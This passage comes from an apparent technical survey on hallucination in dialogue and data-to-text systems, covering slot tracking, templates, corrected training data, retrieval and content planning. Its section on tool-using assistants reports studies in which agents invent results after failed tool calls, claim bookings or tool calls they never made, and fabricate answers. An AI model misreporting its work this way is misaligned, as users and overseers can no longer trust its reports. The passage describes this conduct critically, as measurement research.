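Some of the remaining disagreements have no correct answer. A user who says that a hotel "does not need to have internet" may want a hotel without it or may not care. Ye and colleagues found no reliable way to tell which, so a tracker can score 100% on such labels only by luck.

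### A list of what remains to be said

To avoid wording errors, a generator has to track which slots it has already expressed. Early recurrent networks often failed to do this and omitted or repeated slots. To address the problem, *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015) introduced SC-LSTM, which gives the network an explicit list of the slots it has not yet expressed. SC-LSTM extends the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that uses adjustable gates to control what stays in its memory.

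The list is a vector $d_0$ with a 1 for the type of dialogue act and for each slot value to express, and zeros elsewhere. After each word, the network updates the list:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_{wr} w_t + \alpha W_{hr} h_{t-1}), \qquad d_t = r_t \odot d_{t-1}$$

Here $w_t$ is the current word, $h_{t-1}$ summarises the earlier words in the sentence, the $W$ matrices contain learned weights, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ produces a gate value between 0 and 1 for every entry, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A gate value near 1 keeps a slot on the list, and a value near 0 removes it. Multiplying by a gate value can never increase an entry, so a slot that has dropped to zero cannot come back.

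The remaining list then affects the network's memory $c_t$, which determines the next word:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \hat{c}_t + \tanh(W_{dc} d_t)$$

The first two terms are those of an ordinary LSTM, which keeps part of its old memory and adds new content. The last term adds the slots that the sentence has not yet expressed. For example, one act describes the Red Door Cafe as good for breakfast, located in Cathedral Hill and closed to children. Once the network has written "good for breakfast", the gate for that slot should close, leaving the area and the rule about children still to be expressed.

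Training includes two extra penalties:

$$\|d_T\| + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta\, \xi^{\|d_{t+1} - d_t\|}$$

The first grows with the number of slots still on the list at the end of the sentence. The second penalizes the network for removing several slots after a single word. Wen and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.0001 and $\xi$ to 100. If $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length, the penalty is 0.01 for removing one slot and about 0.067 for removing two at once, over three times the total for removing them one after the other.

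The researchers collected about 5,000 sentences each for restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. The slot errors below are missing and repeated slots as a percentage of all slots.

| System | Slot errors, restaurants | Slot errors, hotels | BLEU, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.1 |
| LSTM without a list | 1.79 | 1.93 | 71.4 |
| LSTM with a handwritten rule for removing slots | 0.63 | 1.53 | 71.7 |
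| SC-LSTM | 0.62 | 0.78 | 71.1 |
| SC-LSTM with two layers | 0.46 | 0.41 | 73.1 |

The learned gates reduced errors, but the figures also reflect a filtering step. Each network generated 20 sentences per act, and a program kept the best five, using a score that heavily penalised the same slot errors that the figures count. The error count also ignores yes/no slots, such as whether a restaurant allows children, because it works by matching placeholders in the text and these slots have none. Wen and colleagues designed the learned gates partly to handle such slots, so the table leaves out some of the cases where the gates should help most.

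Crowd workers rated on a three-point scale whether each sentence contained all the information in the dialogue act. They gave the two-layer SC-LSTM 2.58, a simpler recurrent network with the handwritten removal rule 2.53, and an older statistical generator 2.46. Only the difference from the older generator was statistically significant. The workers also found SC-LSTM's sentences more natural than the simpler network's (2.51 against 2.42). They did not rate the handwritten system, which made no slot errors but repeated the same stiff sentences.

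The dialogue acts in these tests averaged only about two slots. The experiments with cleaned training data showed that SC-LSTM got about 30% of slots wrong on E2E, whose inputs are longer.

### Templates for unfamiliar services

A voice assistant has to describe new services that nobody has written training sentences for. Kale and Rastogi (2020) studied this problem in *Template Guided Text Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, using the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which covers 45 services in 20 domains. Four of the domains appear only in the evaluation data.

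Their method has three steps.

1. The developer of a service writes one simple sentence for each possible action, usually 15 to 30 in total.
2. The program fills in the sentences for the current dialogue act and joins them together. A flight offer might become "The onward flight takes off at 2:40 pm. It is a direct flight."
3. T5-small, a pretrained language model with 60 million parameters, rewrites the result as a natural reply.

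The templates supply the meaning of slots that were absent from the training data, such as one film service's "starring" slot. A model that received only the raw dialogue act wrote "The movie is directed by Antonio Bustorff", presumably because its training data included a slot for directors. The template contained the words "acted in it", and the model that received it kept this meaning.

The table compares three forms of input on the unfamiliar domains. For each system, three crowd workers rated each of 250 replies on how completely it expressed the act.

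| Input to the model | BLEU | Replies with a slot error | Human rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dialogue act | 14.9 | 0.7% | 2.36 |
| Act with slot descriptions | 15.8 | 0.4% | 2.49 |
| Filled templates | 22.2 | 0.0% | 2.55 |
| (Human-written reply) | | | 2.51 |

The slot error rate hardly reflects the problem the raters noticed, because Kale and Rastogi's checker only searches for the slot values. The sentence about Bustorff as a director therefore counts as correct. With raw acts, the model had a lower slot error rate on unfamiliar domains than on familiar ones (0.7% against 1.1%), although its human rating was lower there (2.36 against 2.57). Kale and Rastogi conclude that a near-perfect slot error rate may not be a reliable sign of factual accuracy.

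The accuracy comes from the people who write the templates. The unedited templates have no slot errors by definition, and the model only makes them sound natural. This advantage disappears when there are plenty of training examples. On MultiWOZ, 1.85% of replies had a slot error with templates and 1.27% with raw acts. (Juraska and Walker used MultiWOZ to test a decoding method that tracks omissions through the model's attention.)

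### Are the datasets or the models to blame?

Other dialogue systems chat about a topic instead of completing a booking. At each turn, the system receives a short passage or a few triples and should base its reply on that material. The usual training data comes from crowd workers who chatted in pairs with a passage to draw on.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists check 200 human replies from each of three such datasets. A reply counted as hallucinated if any part of it, including an opinion or a personal experience, did not come from the passage. The linguists then checked 200 replies per dataset from each of three models trained on these conversations. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated replies.

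| Source of the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Crowd workers who labelled a larger sample of 4,000 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia found an even higher rate of hallucination, 74.4%. Models trained on these datasets therefore learn to ignore the passage much of the time. But GPT-2 hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people it imitated, so the datasets cannot be the only cause. Dziri and colleagues suspect several others, including random word choice during generation, but did not test them separately.

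CTRL looks much better on Wizard of Wikipedia because its training includes special markers for objective and well-supported replies. However, 42% of its replies were faithful but uncooperative, and most of these copied large parts of the passage without responding to what the other person had said. Only 19.5% of its replies were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the human replies.

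### Correcting the conversations

In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) corrected part of Wizard of Wikipedia to see how much the training data contributed to hallucination, as other researchers had done with E2E. In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The original reply begins "I absolutely love to surf". The corrected reply says that a bot can't surf, sympathises about the sharks, and explains surfing using the passage.

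Trained crowd workers edited 84.7% of the replies in this way. They had to paraphrase the passage instead of copying it, and admit when it did not contain the answer. They also edited 28.1% of the user's turns so that the conversation still made sense. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the original replies.

Dziri and colleagues then trained T5 on each version, and three people rated each of 200 replies per model.

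| Training | Hallucinated replies | Cooperative (1 to 4) | Engaging (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Corrected conversations | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| Corrected, with contrastive training | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Correcting the data removed more than half of the model's hallucinations, which is good evidence that the original conversations caused much of the problem. But the model trained on the corrected conversations still hallucinated about four times as often as those conversations did (23.2% against 5.6%), so the errors must have other causes as well. Adding contrastive training, which teaches the model to distinguish faithful replies from hallucinated ones, brought a small further improvement.

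Models trained on the corrected data also learned to indicate when they could not answer a question. When the passage did not contain the answer, the best model replied appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original conversations with a method that discards suspicious examples.

### Does conversation need unsupported remarks?

One objection to this work is that it treats normal conversation as an error. People share opinions, tell stories and make small talk, which no passage can fully support. In Dziri and colleagues' audit, personal opinions, feelings and experiences made up 51% to 62% of the hallucinations in the human replies in the three datasets, so the 62% for Wizard of Wikipedia is not a rate of factual error. Li and colleagues' survey partly supports the objection. It classes dialogue in general as an open-ended task, in which the input does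 not contain everything the output should say, but it treats dialogue based on a given source as closer to data-to-text generation.

The strict standard of faithfulness arguably applies only to what a bot claims. The audit classified vague replies such as "Sounds good" separately from hallucinations. In FaithDial, the user may express any opinion, and the bot can still be sociable. Many of its corrected replies state a fact and also ask a question (35.5%) or express an opinion that the passage supports (36.2%). However, a bot that says it loves surfing makes a false claim about itself.

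Dziri and colleagues also cite the higher engagement ratings after training on FaithDial. But raters scored engagement only for replies they had already judged faithful, so the study can't show whether users would have preferred a lively but invented reply. Engagement results on other datasets were mixed. On TopicalChat, training on FaithDial instead of TopicalChat's own conversations cut hallucinated replies from 71.4% to 41.0%, but the engagement score fell from 2.56 to 2.20. On CMU-DoG, the engagement score rose from 1.57 to 2.14.

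Evaluators should probably count opinions separately from factual claims and set the standard by the system's purpose. A companion chatbot may need some harmless invention, but even a casual opinion can matter in a booking assistant. One human-written reply in Kale and Rastogi's data calls a place "a nice greek restaurant", though the dialogue act gives only its name and cuisine. Most users would ignore "nice", but some might take it as a recommendation.

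### Replacing wrong names

A program can correct a model's replies after generation, without retraining the model. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) does this for conversations based on a knowledge graph, a network of facts stored as triples.

In one study, crowd workers checked 1,500 replies from a GPT-2 model trained on conversations linked to a knowledge graph. About 21% of replies contained a hallucination when the model always chose the most likely word, and 40% did when it picked at random from the 20 most likely. Most hallucinations were unsupported additions, often involving a wrong name. In the training conversations, 54.8% of the human replies also mentioned names that neither the conversation nor the nearby part of the graph supported.

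Neural Path Hunter repairs names in four steps:

1. A classifier marks names that seem unsupported. It learned to do this from correct replies in which a program had replaced or swapped the names.
2. The program blanks out the marked names.
3. A language model uses the conversation and the rest of the reply to work out what kind of name belongs in each gap.
4. The program searches the facts close to the current topic in the graph and inserts the best match.

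In one conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2 wrote that he was also the author of *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. The program replaced these titles with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

People judged 200 of GPT-2's flagged replies before and after the repair. The share with a hallucination fell from 97.5% to 56.5%, and the share they considered fluent fell from 92.5% to 88.5%. Results for two other models were similar. This test did not include errors that the classifier had missed, and in a separate test the classifier found only 61% of the hallucinated text that people had marked. Together, these results suggest that the method would fix very roughly a quarter of all hallucinations. The method replaces only names, so it cannot remove an invented opinion or a false statement without a name in it.

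### Finding the passage first

Chatbots often answer without a source text and rely on what they learned in training. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 was asked about the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho and described him as a former Korean Go champion. Cho himself marked the false statements in the reply.

Shuster and colleagues had their chatbots look for relevant passages before answering. A neural network turns the conversation into a vector and compares it with stored vectors for a large collection of documents. The chatbot then writes its reply using the closest matches. In one version, the probability of a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ is a weighted average over the retrieved passages $z$:

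$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The weight $p(z \mid x)$ is higher for passages that seem more relevant. Retrieval is harder in a conversation than for a single question because an early remark may no longer matter. One variant therefore retrieves passages for separate turns, and another writes a draft reply and uses it for a second search.

The researchers report that their best models produced over 60% fewer hallucinated replies than models without retrieval, according to both automatic measures and human ratings. The reduction was even greater for topics outside the training data.

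However, retrieval can introduce something like a state error. If the search finds a passage about a different person with the same name, a chatbot can follow it faithfully and still give the wrong answer. Comparing the reply with the passage would not reveal the mistake.

### Assistants that misreport their tools

Many current assistants use a large language model for the whole task. The model reads the request, selects a tool (such as a search engine, database or booking service), writes the inputs for the call and reports the result. These inputs now serve much of the purpose of the dialogue state, and an error in them has a similar effect to an error in the state.

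*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) estimates the effect of putting a single wrong input into a tool call, across 13 models and using tools whose responses can be replayed exactly. The input was in the right format, much like a booking for five instead of six. It raised the agents' error rate by 22.0 percentage points overall, and by 44.7 points when the tool returned no error. An error message presumably gives the agent a chance to notice the problem.

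The result depended on how the study measured errors. These figures come from a program that compared the agents' answers with the correct tool results. LLM judges detected only a fraction of the effect, and a simple text search suggested the opposite effect. Some models also often claimed to have used tools they had not called, but the study attributes this largely to the software connecting the models to the tools.

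Agents may also invent a result when a tool returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding one, after 10% to 25% of failed tool calls, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. None of the nine prompts the study examined from widely used agent software included instructions for handling failed tool calls. Clear error messages therefore seem to be an easy and effective precaution.

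An agent may not report the right answer even when a tool returns it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) examines agents that run scientific simulations with long outputs. Some agents received the output in their prompt, up to a length limit, and others had to look it up in a file using an outline. The study recorded separately whether the correct value appeared in what the agent received and whether the agent gave it as its answer. Agents in both conditions computed the correct value about as often, but those with the file used it in their answers less often. Only the delivery of the output differed, so a better simulator would not have removed this difference.

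An agent can also claim to have done something it has not. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for office software, distinguishes false claims that a task is complete from claims about actions that do not appear in the agent's log. An assistant that says "I've booked your table" without calling the booking service makes the second kind of claim. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) instead uses an LLM judge to assess whether an agent's response at a critical moment was faithful to the context the agent had received. When a user asked a question outside the agent's scope, for example, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model made up plausible answers.

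*Agent-Diff* also evaluates agents by the changes they make to the software's data, which is a more direct test than reading their replies. In a benchmark, the tester knows what the user wanted, so comparing the changes with that request can reveal a table booked for five instead of six. A real booking service has no correct answer to compare against, so it has to ask the user.

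## Trials of content planning and copying

A dialogue system selects the content of a response before generating its wording. Most neural networks that generate longer texts do both at once. Between 2018 and 2021, several teams separated the two steps again. Their systems first produce a content plan, an explicit selection and ordering of facts, and then generate the text from it.

### Why a plan should prevent hallucinations

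Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, split the probability of a text $y$ for a set of records $r$ into two factors, with a plan $z$ in between:

$$p(y \mid r) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid r)\, p(y \mid r, z)$$

Their program searches for the most likely plan, and then for the most likely text given that plan. The plan is a sequence of pointers, each to one record, such as the Boston Celtics' 105 points. The planner may select a dull fact or omit an important one, but it can't invent one, because it can only point to existing records. Any hallucination must therefore arise when the network writes the text. Writing should also be easier, since the network works from a short, ordered list instead of 628 unordered records.

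The guarantee holds only if the plan consists of pointers, because a language model that writes its plan in ordinary words can put a false number in the plan.

### Copying a value from the wrong record

To make the wording more reliable, most of these networks can also copy words and numbers directly from the input. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation*, use a common version of this copy mechanism. The probability that the next word is $y_t$ is

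$$P(y_t) = p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(y_t) + (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) \sum_{i:\, r_i = y_t} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Here $p_{\text{gen}}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates for every word. When it is near 1, the network generates a word from its vocabulary, and when it is near 0, the network copies a value from the input. The attention weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ measures how strongly the network focuses on record $i$ at step $t$, and the weights add up to 1. In "Thomas scored 23 points", $p_{\text{gen}}$ should be high for "scored" and low for "23".

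Copying makes the network less likely to write a number that appears nowhere in the table, but the number may still come from the wrong record. In one game between the Celtics and the Indiana Pacers, Isaiah Thomas had 5 assists, while Jeff Teague and Kelly Olynyk had 4 each. Suppose that when the network is about to write Thomas's assists, it puts a weight of 0.40 on his record, 0.25 on each of the other two and 0.10 elsewhere, and the switch is at 0.1. Copying then gives "5" a probability of 0.36 and "4" a probability of 0.45, because the formula adds up the weights of all records with the same value. The network would probably write that Thomas had 4 assists, even though his record had the largest weight.

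Generated reports contain many errors of this type. Puduppully and colleagues' network, which both plans and copies, correctly gave the Golden State Warriors' record as 10–2, but in the same sentence called them "the Warriors (6–6)", using the Celtics' record. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reproduces another of the network's reports, in which the Utah Jazz made 52 percent of their three-point shots. That was the Warriors' figure, and the Jazz had made 33 percent. Checking only whether each number appears in the table would miss both errors.

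### Sentence plans for WebNLG

The texts in WebNLG have to express every triple in the input, so the plan only has to arrange them, but there are many ways to do this. Given that John was born in London and works for IBM, a writer can put either fact first, start from John, London or IBM, and use one sentence or two. Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) count 12 possible structures for these two facts in *Step-by-Step*, which presents a system that works in four steps.

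1. A program lists every possible plan. It tries all ways of dividing the triples into sentences and, for each sentence, all ways of ordering and linking them. Every plan contains each triple exactly once. One input with four triples has 1,295 plans, and one with five has 9,460.
2. The program scores the plans and keeps the best one.
3. A neural network built for machine translation turns each sentence plan into a sentence, with placeholders for the names.
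4. The program replaces the placeholders with the names from the input.

The score rewards plans that resemble the way people arranged similar facts in the training texts:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i} p(d_i \mid r_i) \;\cdot\; p(n \mid N) \;\cdot\; p(s \mid N) \;\cdot\; \prod_{j} p(r_{j+1} \mid r_j)$$

The first factor covers the direction $d_i$ of each relation $r_i$. For example, 68% of the training plans reverse "manager", as in "the club is managed by him". The second covers the number of relations, $n$, that a text with $N$ triples usually reverses. The third covers how writers divide $N$ triples into sentences, for example, seven triples into sentences of three, two and two. The last covers which relations tend to follow each other within a sentence, such as birthplace and date of birth.

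Moryossef compared the system with a strong end-to-end network that generated text directly from the triples. That network also had a copy mechanism and a checklist of facts still to express. Moryossef marked by hand the outputs for 139 inputs, containing 440 triples in total, without knowing which system had produced each text.

| | With a plan | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
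| Omitted | 6 | 41 |
| Worded wrongly | 17 | 39 |
| Repeated or invented facts | 3 | 29 |

Planning removed most of the omissions and additions and more than half of the wrong wordings. The BLEU scores barely reflected this improvement, at 47.4 for the planning system and 46.5 for the end-to-end network.

Some of this gain may come from cleaner training data. To train the wording network, the researchers had to match each reference text to the plan it followed, and their program managed this for only 76% of the texts. A reference that leaves out a name usually fails the matching, so this step probably removed some divergent references. If the end-to-end network trained on all the references, it learned from worse examples.

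A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct sentence, either. From one of the lower-ranked plans, the network wrote that "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders". The sentence has both names in the order the plan required, but it reverses the fact. The network also included all the required names less often when the subject was new, in 66.7% of sentences compared with 98.9% for subjects from the training data.

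This system words each sentence separately and doesn't use pronouns, so three sentences in a text about the astronaut William Anders all begin with his full name. Crowd workers still rated its texts about as fluent as the end-to-end network's and only slightly less fluent than the human-written ones, although a common objection to plans is that they make text stiff.

### Pipelines and end-to-end networks

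Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, divided the work further, into a pipeline of five steps, four of which can use a neural network. Given three facts about the football manager Massimo Drago, the pipeline should put his former clubs before his current job, divide the facts into two sentences, write a template with numbered gaps, and fill the gaps with "Massimo Drago" the first time and "he" later. Simple rules then correct the verb forms and articles.

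The researchers built the pipeline and an end-to-end system twice each, once with a recurrent network and once with a transformer. Crowd workers rated how clearly each text expressed the data on a scale of 1 to 7. Two of the researchers also checked 75 texts per system for missing and extra facts.

| System | Rating, familiar subjects | Rating, new subjects | Texts with all input facts | Texts with extra facts |
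|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, recurrent | 5.48 | 4.67 | 67% | 1% |
| Pipeline, transformer | 5.49 | 3.64 | 68% | 8% |
| End-to-end, recurrent | 5.21 | 3.03 | 47% | 41% |
| End-to-end, transformer | 5.15 | 3.81 | 39% | 53% |
| Rule-based program | 5.35 | 5.24 | 91% | 0% |
| Human writers | 5.80 | 5.63 | 99% | 12% |

The clearest difference is in the last column, where about half of the end-to-end texts contained extra facts, compared with very few from the pipelines. One input described the Swedish songwriter Ace Wilder, and the training data had no subjects of this type. The recurrent pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter", which leaves out two of the four facts. For the same input, the end-to-end transformer wrote about a test pilot called Elliot See, who was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis.

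Castro Ferreira and colleagues conclude that pipelines handle new subjects better than end-to-end systems. The ratings support this for the recurrent network but not for the transformer, whose end-to-end version scored slightly higher. The pipelines also had training examples for every intermediate step and a rule that inserted unfamiliar names exactly as they appear in the data, which gave them an advantage in the comparison.

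The study also supports the main objection to pipelines, that later steps can't repair earlier errors. In the recurrent pipeline, 77% of the texts still had all their facts after the ordering step, 73% after the division into sentences, and 67% at the end. Most of the losses occurred before the pipeline had chosen any words, because the ordering step was a neural network that generated a list of relations and could leave some out. Moryossef and colleagues' planner can't lose a fact this way, since it only considers complete plans. But it has to list every such plan, which becomes impossible with more than a few triples.

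### Planning a basketball report

RotoWire needs a different kind of planner, because a good report mentions only a small part of the table. Puduppully and colleagues trained theirs on plans that a program had recovered from the human-written reports, using a fact extractor like the one used to compute relation precision. On the test set, their system's relation precision was 87.5%, compared with 74.8% for Wiseman and colleagues' copying network and 99.9% for the template system. The number of correct records per report rose from the copying network's 24 to 34.

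Crowd workers found a smaller improvement. They counted 1.09 contradicted facts per sentence without the plan and 0.90 with it, compared with 0.28 in the human-written reports. Supported facts per sentence rose from 3.19 to 4.90. The share of facts that were contradicted therefore fell from about 25% to 16%, mainly because sentences generated with the plan contained more supported facts.

To see how much a better plan would help, Puduppully and colleagues gave the network plans taken from the human-written reports. Its choice of facts then closely matched the journalists', but relation precision on the development data rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. Some of the remaining errors probably came from the extractor, but the result suggests that, with a good plan, the network's main problem was stating the chosen facts correctly. Chen and colleagues tried to improve the wording by recalculating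 the importance of each planned record after every word, and reached a relation precision of 89.3% on the test set. Their network still made errors, such as describing Stephen Curry and Klay Thompson, who both played for the Warriors, as leading the Jazz.

A less detailed plan worked much better. In *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Puduppully and Lapata, 2021), the plan specifies only which players, teams or events each paragraph is about. The network receives all the statistics for those players and teams and selects from them as it generates the text. The table shows relation precision for this and other systems on basketball reports and on a larger set of baseball reports.

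| System | Basketball | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Copying network without a plan | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| Plan of single records | 87.6% | 81.3% |
| Plan of paragraphs | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Same network without the paragraph plan | 81.3% | 92.7% |
| Templates | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The fourth row is the best test of planning, because the systems it compares use the same network to write the text. The paragraph plan added 16 percentage points in basketball but fewer than two in baseball. A plan of single records did worse in baseball than no plan. Planning by itself therefore does not reliably help, and the type of plan matters a great deal. Paragraph plans may work better because they keep each player's name and statistics together, which should make it harder to copy another player's number.

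Crowd workers found 0.27 contradicted facts per sentence in the basketball reports generated with paragraph plans and 0.91 in those from the copying network. In baseball, the figures were 0.25 and 0.72. Puduppully and Lapata told the workers to ignore unsupported additions, so these counts cover only contradictions. The workers also didn't see texts from the planning network without its plan, so their counts can't be used to measure how much of the improvement came from planning.

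The workers rated these baseball reports about as coherent as the human-written ones and far more coherent than the template-based ones. They rated the basketball reports less coherent than the human-written ones but still much more coherent than the template-based ones.

The remaining errors again involve values from the wrong record. One report said that both the Lakers and the Jazz had made 30 percent of their three-point shots, when the Lakers had made only 24 percent. Puduppully and Lapata suggest that the network copied the Jazz's figure because it had predicted one higher than 24. In a baseball report, the network named the pitcher from the next play.

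### Doing the arithmetic first

Neither a plan nor a copy mechanism helps when the table lacks the needed fact. To write that the Hawks "edged" the Nets, a network needs the winner and the margin. Nie and colleagues therefore had a program calculate such facts in advance. Its two operations were subtraction, which gives the margin, and a search for the largest value in a column, which finds the top scorer.

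The network encodes these results separately from the table, and a second switch controls how much each word depends on them. Another component sorts the margins into five overlapping groups so that the network can learn which verbs fit which margins. After training, the network used "edge" only for margins below five points and "rout" only for margins of ten points or more.

Three annotators who knew basketball checked 50 generated headlines and excerpts from 15 longer reports. The table shows the average number of contradicted facts. "Derived" facts follow from the input data but are not listed in it.

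| | Headlines: listed facts | Headlines: derived facts | Reports: listed facts | Reports: derived facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network | 0.44 | 0.16 | 3.75 | 0.89 |
| With results as extra table entries | 0.24 | 0.07 | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| Full method | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.18 |

For one game that the Hawks won 114–111, the copying network generated "nets rally from 17 down to top nets 111-111". The full method gave the right winner, score and top scorer.

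The second row gives the results when the program only adds its calculations to the table. Contradictions about derived facts fell by about half, which supports the view that networks make these errors because they can't do the calculation. But in the longer reports, contradictions about listed facts rose, perhaps because the network had more numbers to confuse. Unsupported additions were more persistent, which makes sense because calculating the margin doesn't stop a network from inventing a comeback. Even with the full method, they fell only from 2.82 to 2.07 in the longer reports.

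The program applied both operations to every numeric column, although no report would mention most of those columns. The number of results would grow quickly with more operations or larger tables, so a system needs a way to choose which calculations are worth doing.

### Language models that plan

A large language model can make that decision itself. Chiang and colleagues' method prompts GPT-4o mini to choose operations on the tables, such as selecting rows, filtering, sorting or counting. A program carries them out and returns smaller tables, and the model can then choose further operations, up to five levels deep. The model writes a short text about each final table and merges the texts into one report. Chain-of-Table, an earlier method, also changes the table step by step, but in a single sequence. The table shows relation precision for these methods and two simpler ones.

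| Method | Badminton | Basketball | Baseball | Cost per basketball report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 82.7% | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.06 cents |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 81.4% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0.06 cents |
| Chain-of-Table | 94.3% | 95.0% | 88.7% | 1.25 cents |
| Chiang and colleagues' method | 95.8% | 95.1% | 87.0% | 0.77 cents |

Two different planning methods improved results in badminton by about 12 and 13 points. Planning helped by about one point in basketball and did not help in baseball. The badminton test set has only nine matches, and each method ran only once, but gains this large from both methods are unlikely to be chance.

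The human ratings also differ between the sports. In badminton, 39% of the facts that raters counted in the step-by-step reports were contradicted, compared with 11% in Chiang and colleagues' reports. In baseball, the share was 11% for both methods. Chiang and colleagues' baseball reports averaged 0.89 contradicted and 7.11 supported facts, compared with 1.67 and 13.44 in the step-by-step reports, so they had fewer errors only because they contained fewer facts. The raters didn't assess reports from the plain prompt.

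Chiang and colleagues also removed the operations one at a time and found that selecting tables, rows and columns mattered most. Without counting, sorting and filtering, the badminton reports contained fewer facts but were more precise. The method therefore seems to help mainly by giving the model less to read at once, rather than by doing its arithmetic.

Plans written in ordinary words have produced weaker results. In *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, Haussmann (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models to write a few questions and answers about a table before describing it. For example, a plan might contain the question "What percentage of young women in Mali are in the highest group for empowerment?" and the answer "13%." Haussmann measured faithfulness with a trained metric whose scores correlate at 0.59 with human judgments.

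In English, the score rose from 0.513 to 0.523. Haussmann considers this a real improvement because the metric's scores vary little, but without human ratings such a small difference is weak evidence. When the same model was trained on eight languages, the score fell from 0.552 to 0.542 with translated plans and to 0.525 with English ones.

Two problems account for much of this. Translation errors in the training plans carried over into the models, which is consistent with the objection about pipelines. The models also often failed to use their own plans. In one case, the plan correctly gave 88% as the figure for 2003, but the description mentioned only the year. Pointers would prevent false numbers in the plan, but they wouldn't make the model use the plan.

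Systems that answer questions about tables can leave more of the work to a database. In *Weaver* (2025), a language model writes a plan in which each step is either a database query or a task for the model, such as interpreting a comment. A model checks the plan for gaps, the system runs the steps, and a model then writes the answer from the resulting table. The database does the sorting and adding, so those results are correct if the query is correct. But the writer of a match report has no question to work from and has to decide which facts are interesting.

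### Do large models still need a plan?

Short inputs probably don't need a separate content plan. The largest models in Kochelka and colleagues' experiment put up to nine triples into words almost without error, working directly from the triples. Moryossef and colleagues' planner mostly prevented omissions and additions that occurred because the network tracked its input poorly. Large models now rarely make such errors with so few facts. Their more typical error is adding information from general knowledge, which can happen even with a perfect plan.

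The case for planning is stronger when the model has to find a few facts in a large table or calculate new ones. Even then, the evidence from large language models is mixed, and GPT-4o mini is well behind the best models of 2026. A stronger model may read the full badminton table without help, or it may make better plans.

*Replacing Multi-Step Assembly of Data Preparation Pipelines with One-Step LLM Pipeline Generation* (2026) criticises table-based question answering systems that are slow and expensive for live use because they call a model up to ten times and need models with at least 70 billion parameters. Chiang and colleagues' method took 34 seconds per basketball report, compared with 6 for the plain prompt. That delay hardly matters for a match report, but a user waiting for a booking assistant to reply would notice it.

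## Trials of output checking, changed training and written rules

A content plan specifies which facts a text should express, but the model can still misstate them. Some remedies check the wording while the model produces it. Others change how the model learns to write, or replace it with a program of fixed rules. Their results need careful reading because a generator that expresses fewer facts usually makes fewer errors, and a system tends to score well on any measure used to build it.

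### Reranking finished texts

Beam search produces several complete texts, and a system normally outputs the most probable one. A reranker instead estimates how many slots each candidate omits or gets wrong, and outputs the candidate with the fewest errors. Juraska and Walker tried this with ten candidates per input, using their handwritten slot checker to estimate the errors. They also developed SEA-GUIDE, a reranker that estimates the errors from the network's attention weights and so needs no handwritten rules. The table shows slot error rates for T5-small, fine-tuned separately on each dataset.

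| Method | ViGGO | E2E | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest word each time | 1.65% | 1.60% | 1.15% |
| Beam search | 0.95% | 2.85% | 1.06% |
| Beam search, reranked by slot checker | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Beam search, reranked by SEA-GUIDE | 0.49% | 0.04% | 0.60% |

On E2E, beam search made more errors than choosing the most likely word at each step, perhaps because the most probable text often leaves out a slot. Reranking the ten candidates removed about 99% of the errors, so a better text was nearly always among them. Dušek and colleagues' reranker had also removed most of the errors made by a network trained on the noisy E2E data.

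The slot checker's own row is biased in its favor, because the same program chose the texts and then scored them. If the checker has no pattern for an error, the reranker can't avoid that error and the score won't include it. People had confirmed that the checker was accurate, but only on texts it had not selected.

SEA-GUIDE largely avoids this problem. Juraska and Walker found three patterns in the attention weights that show which slots a text has expressed.

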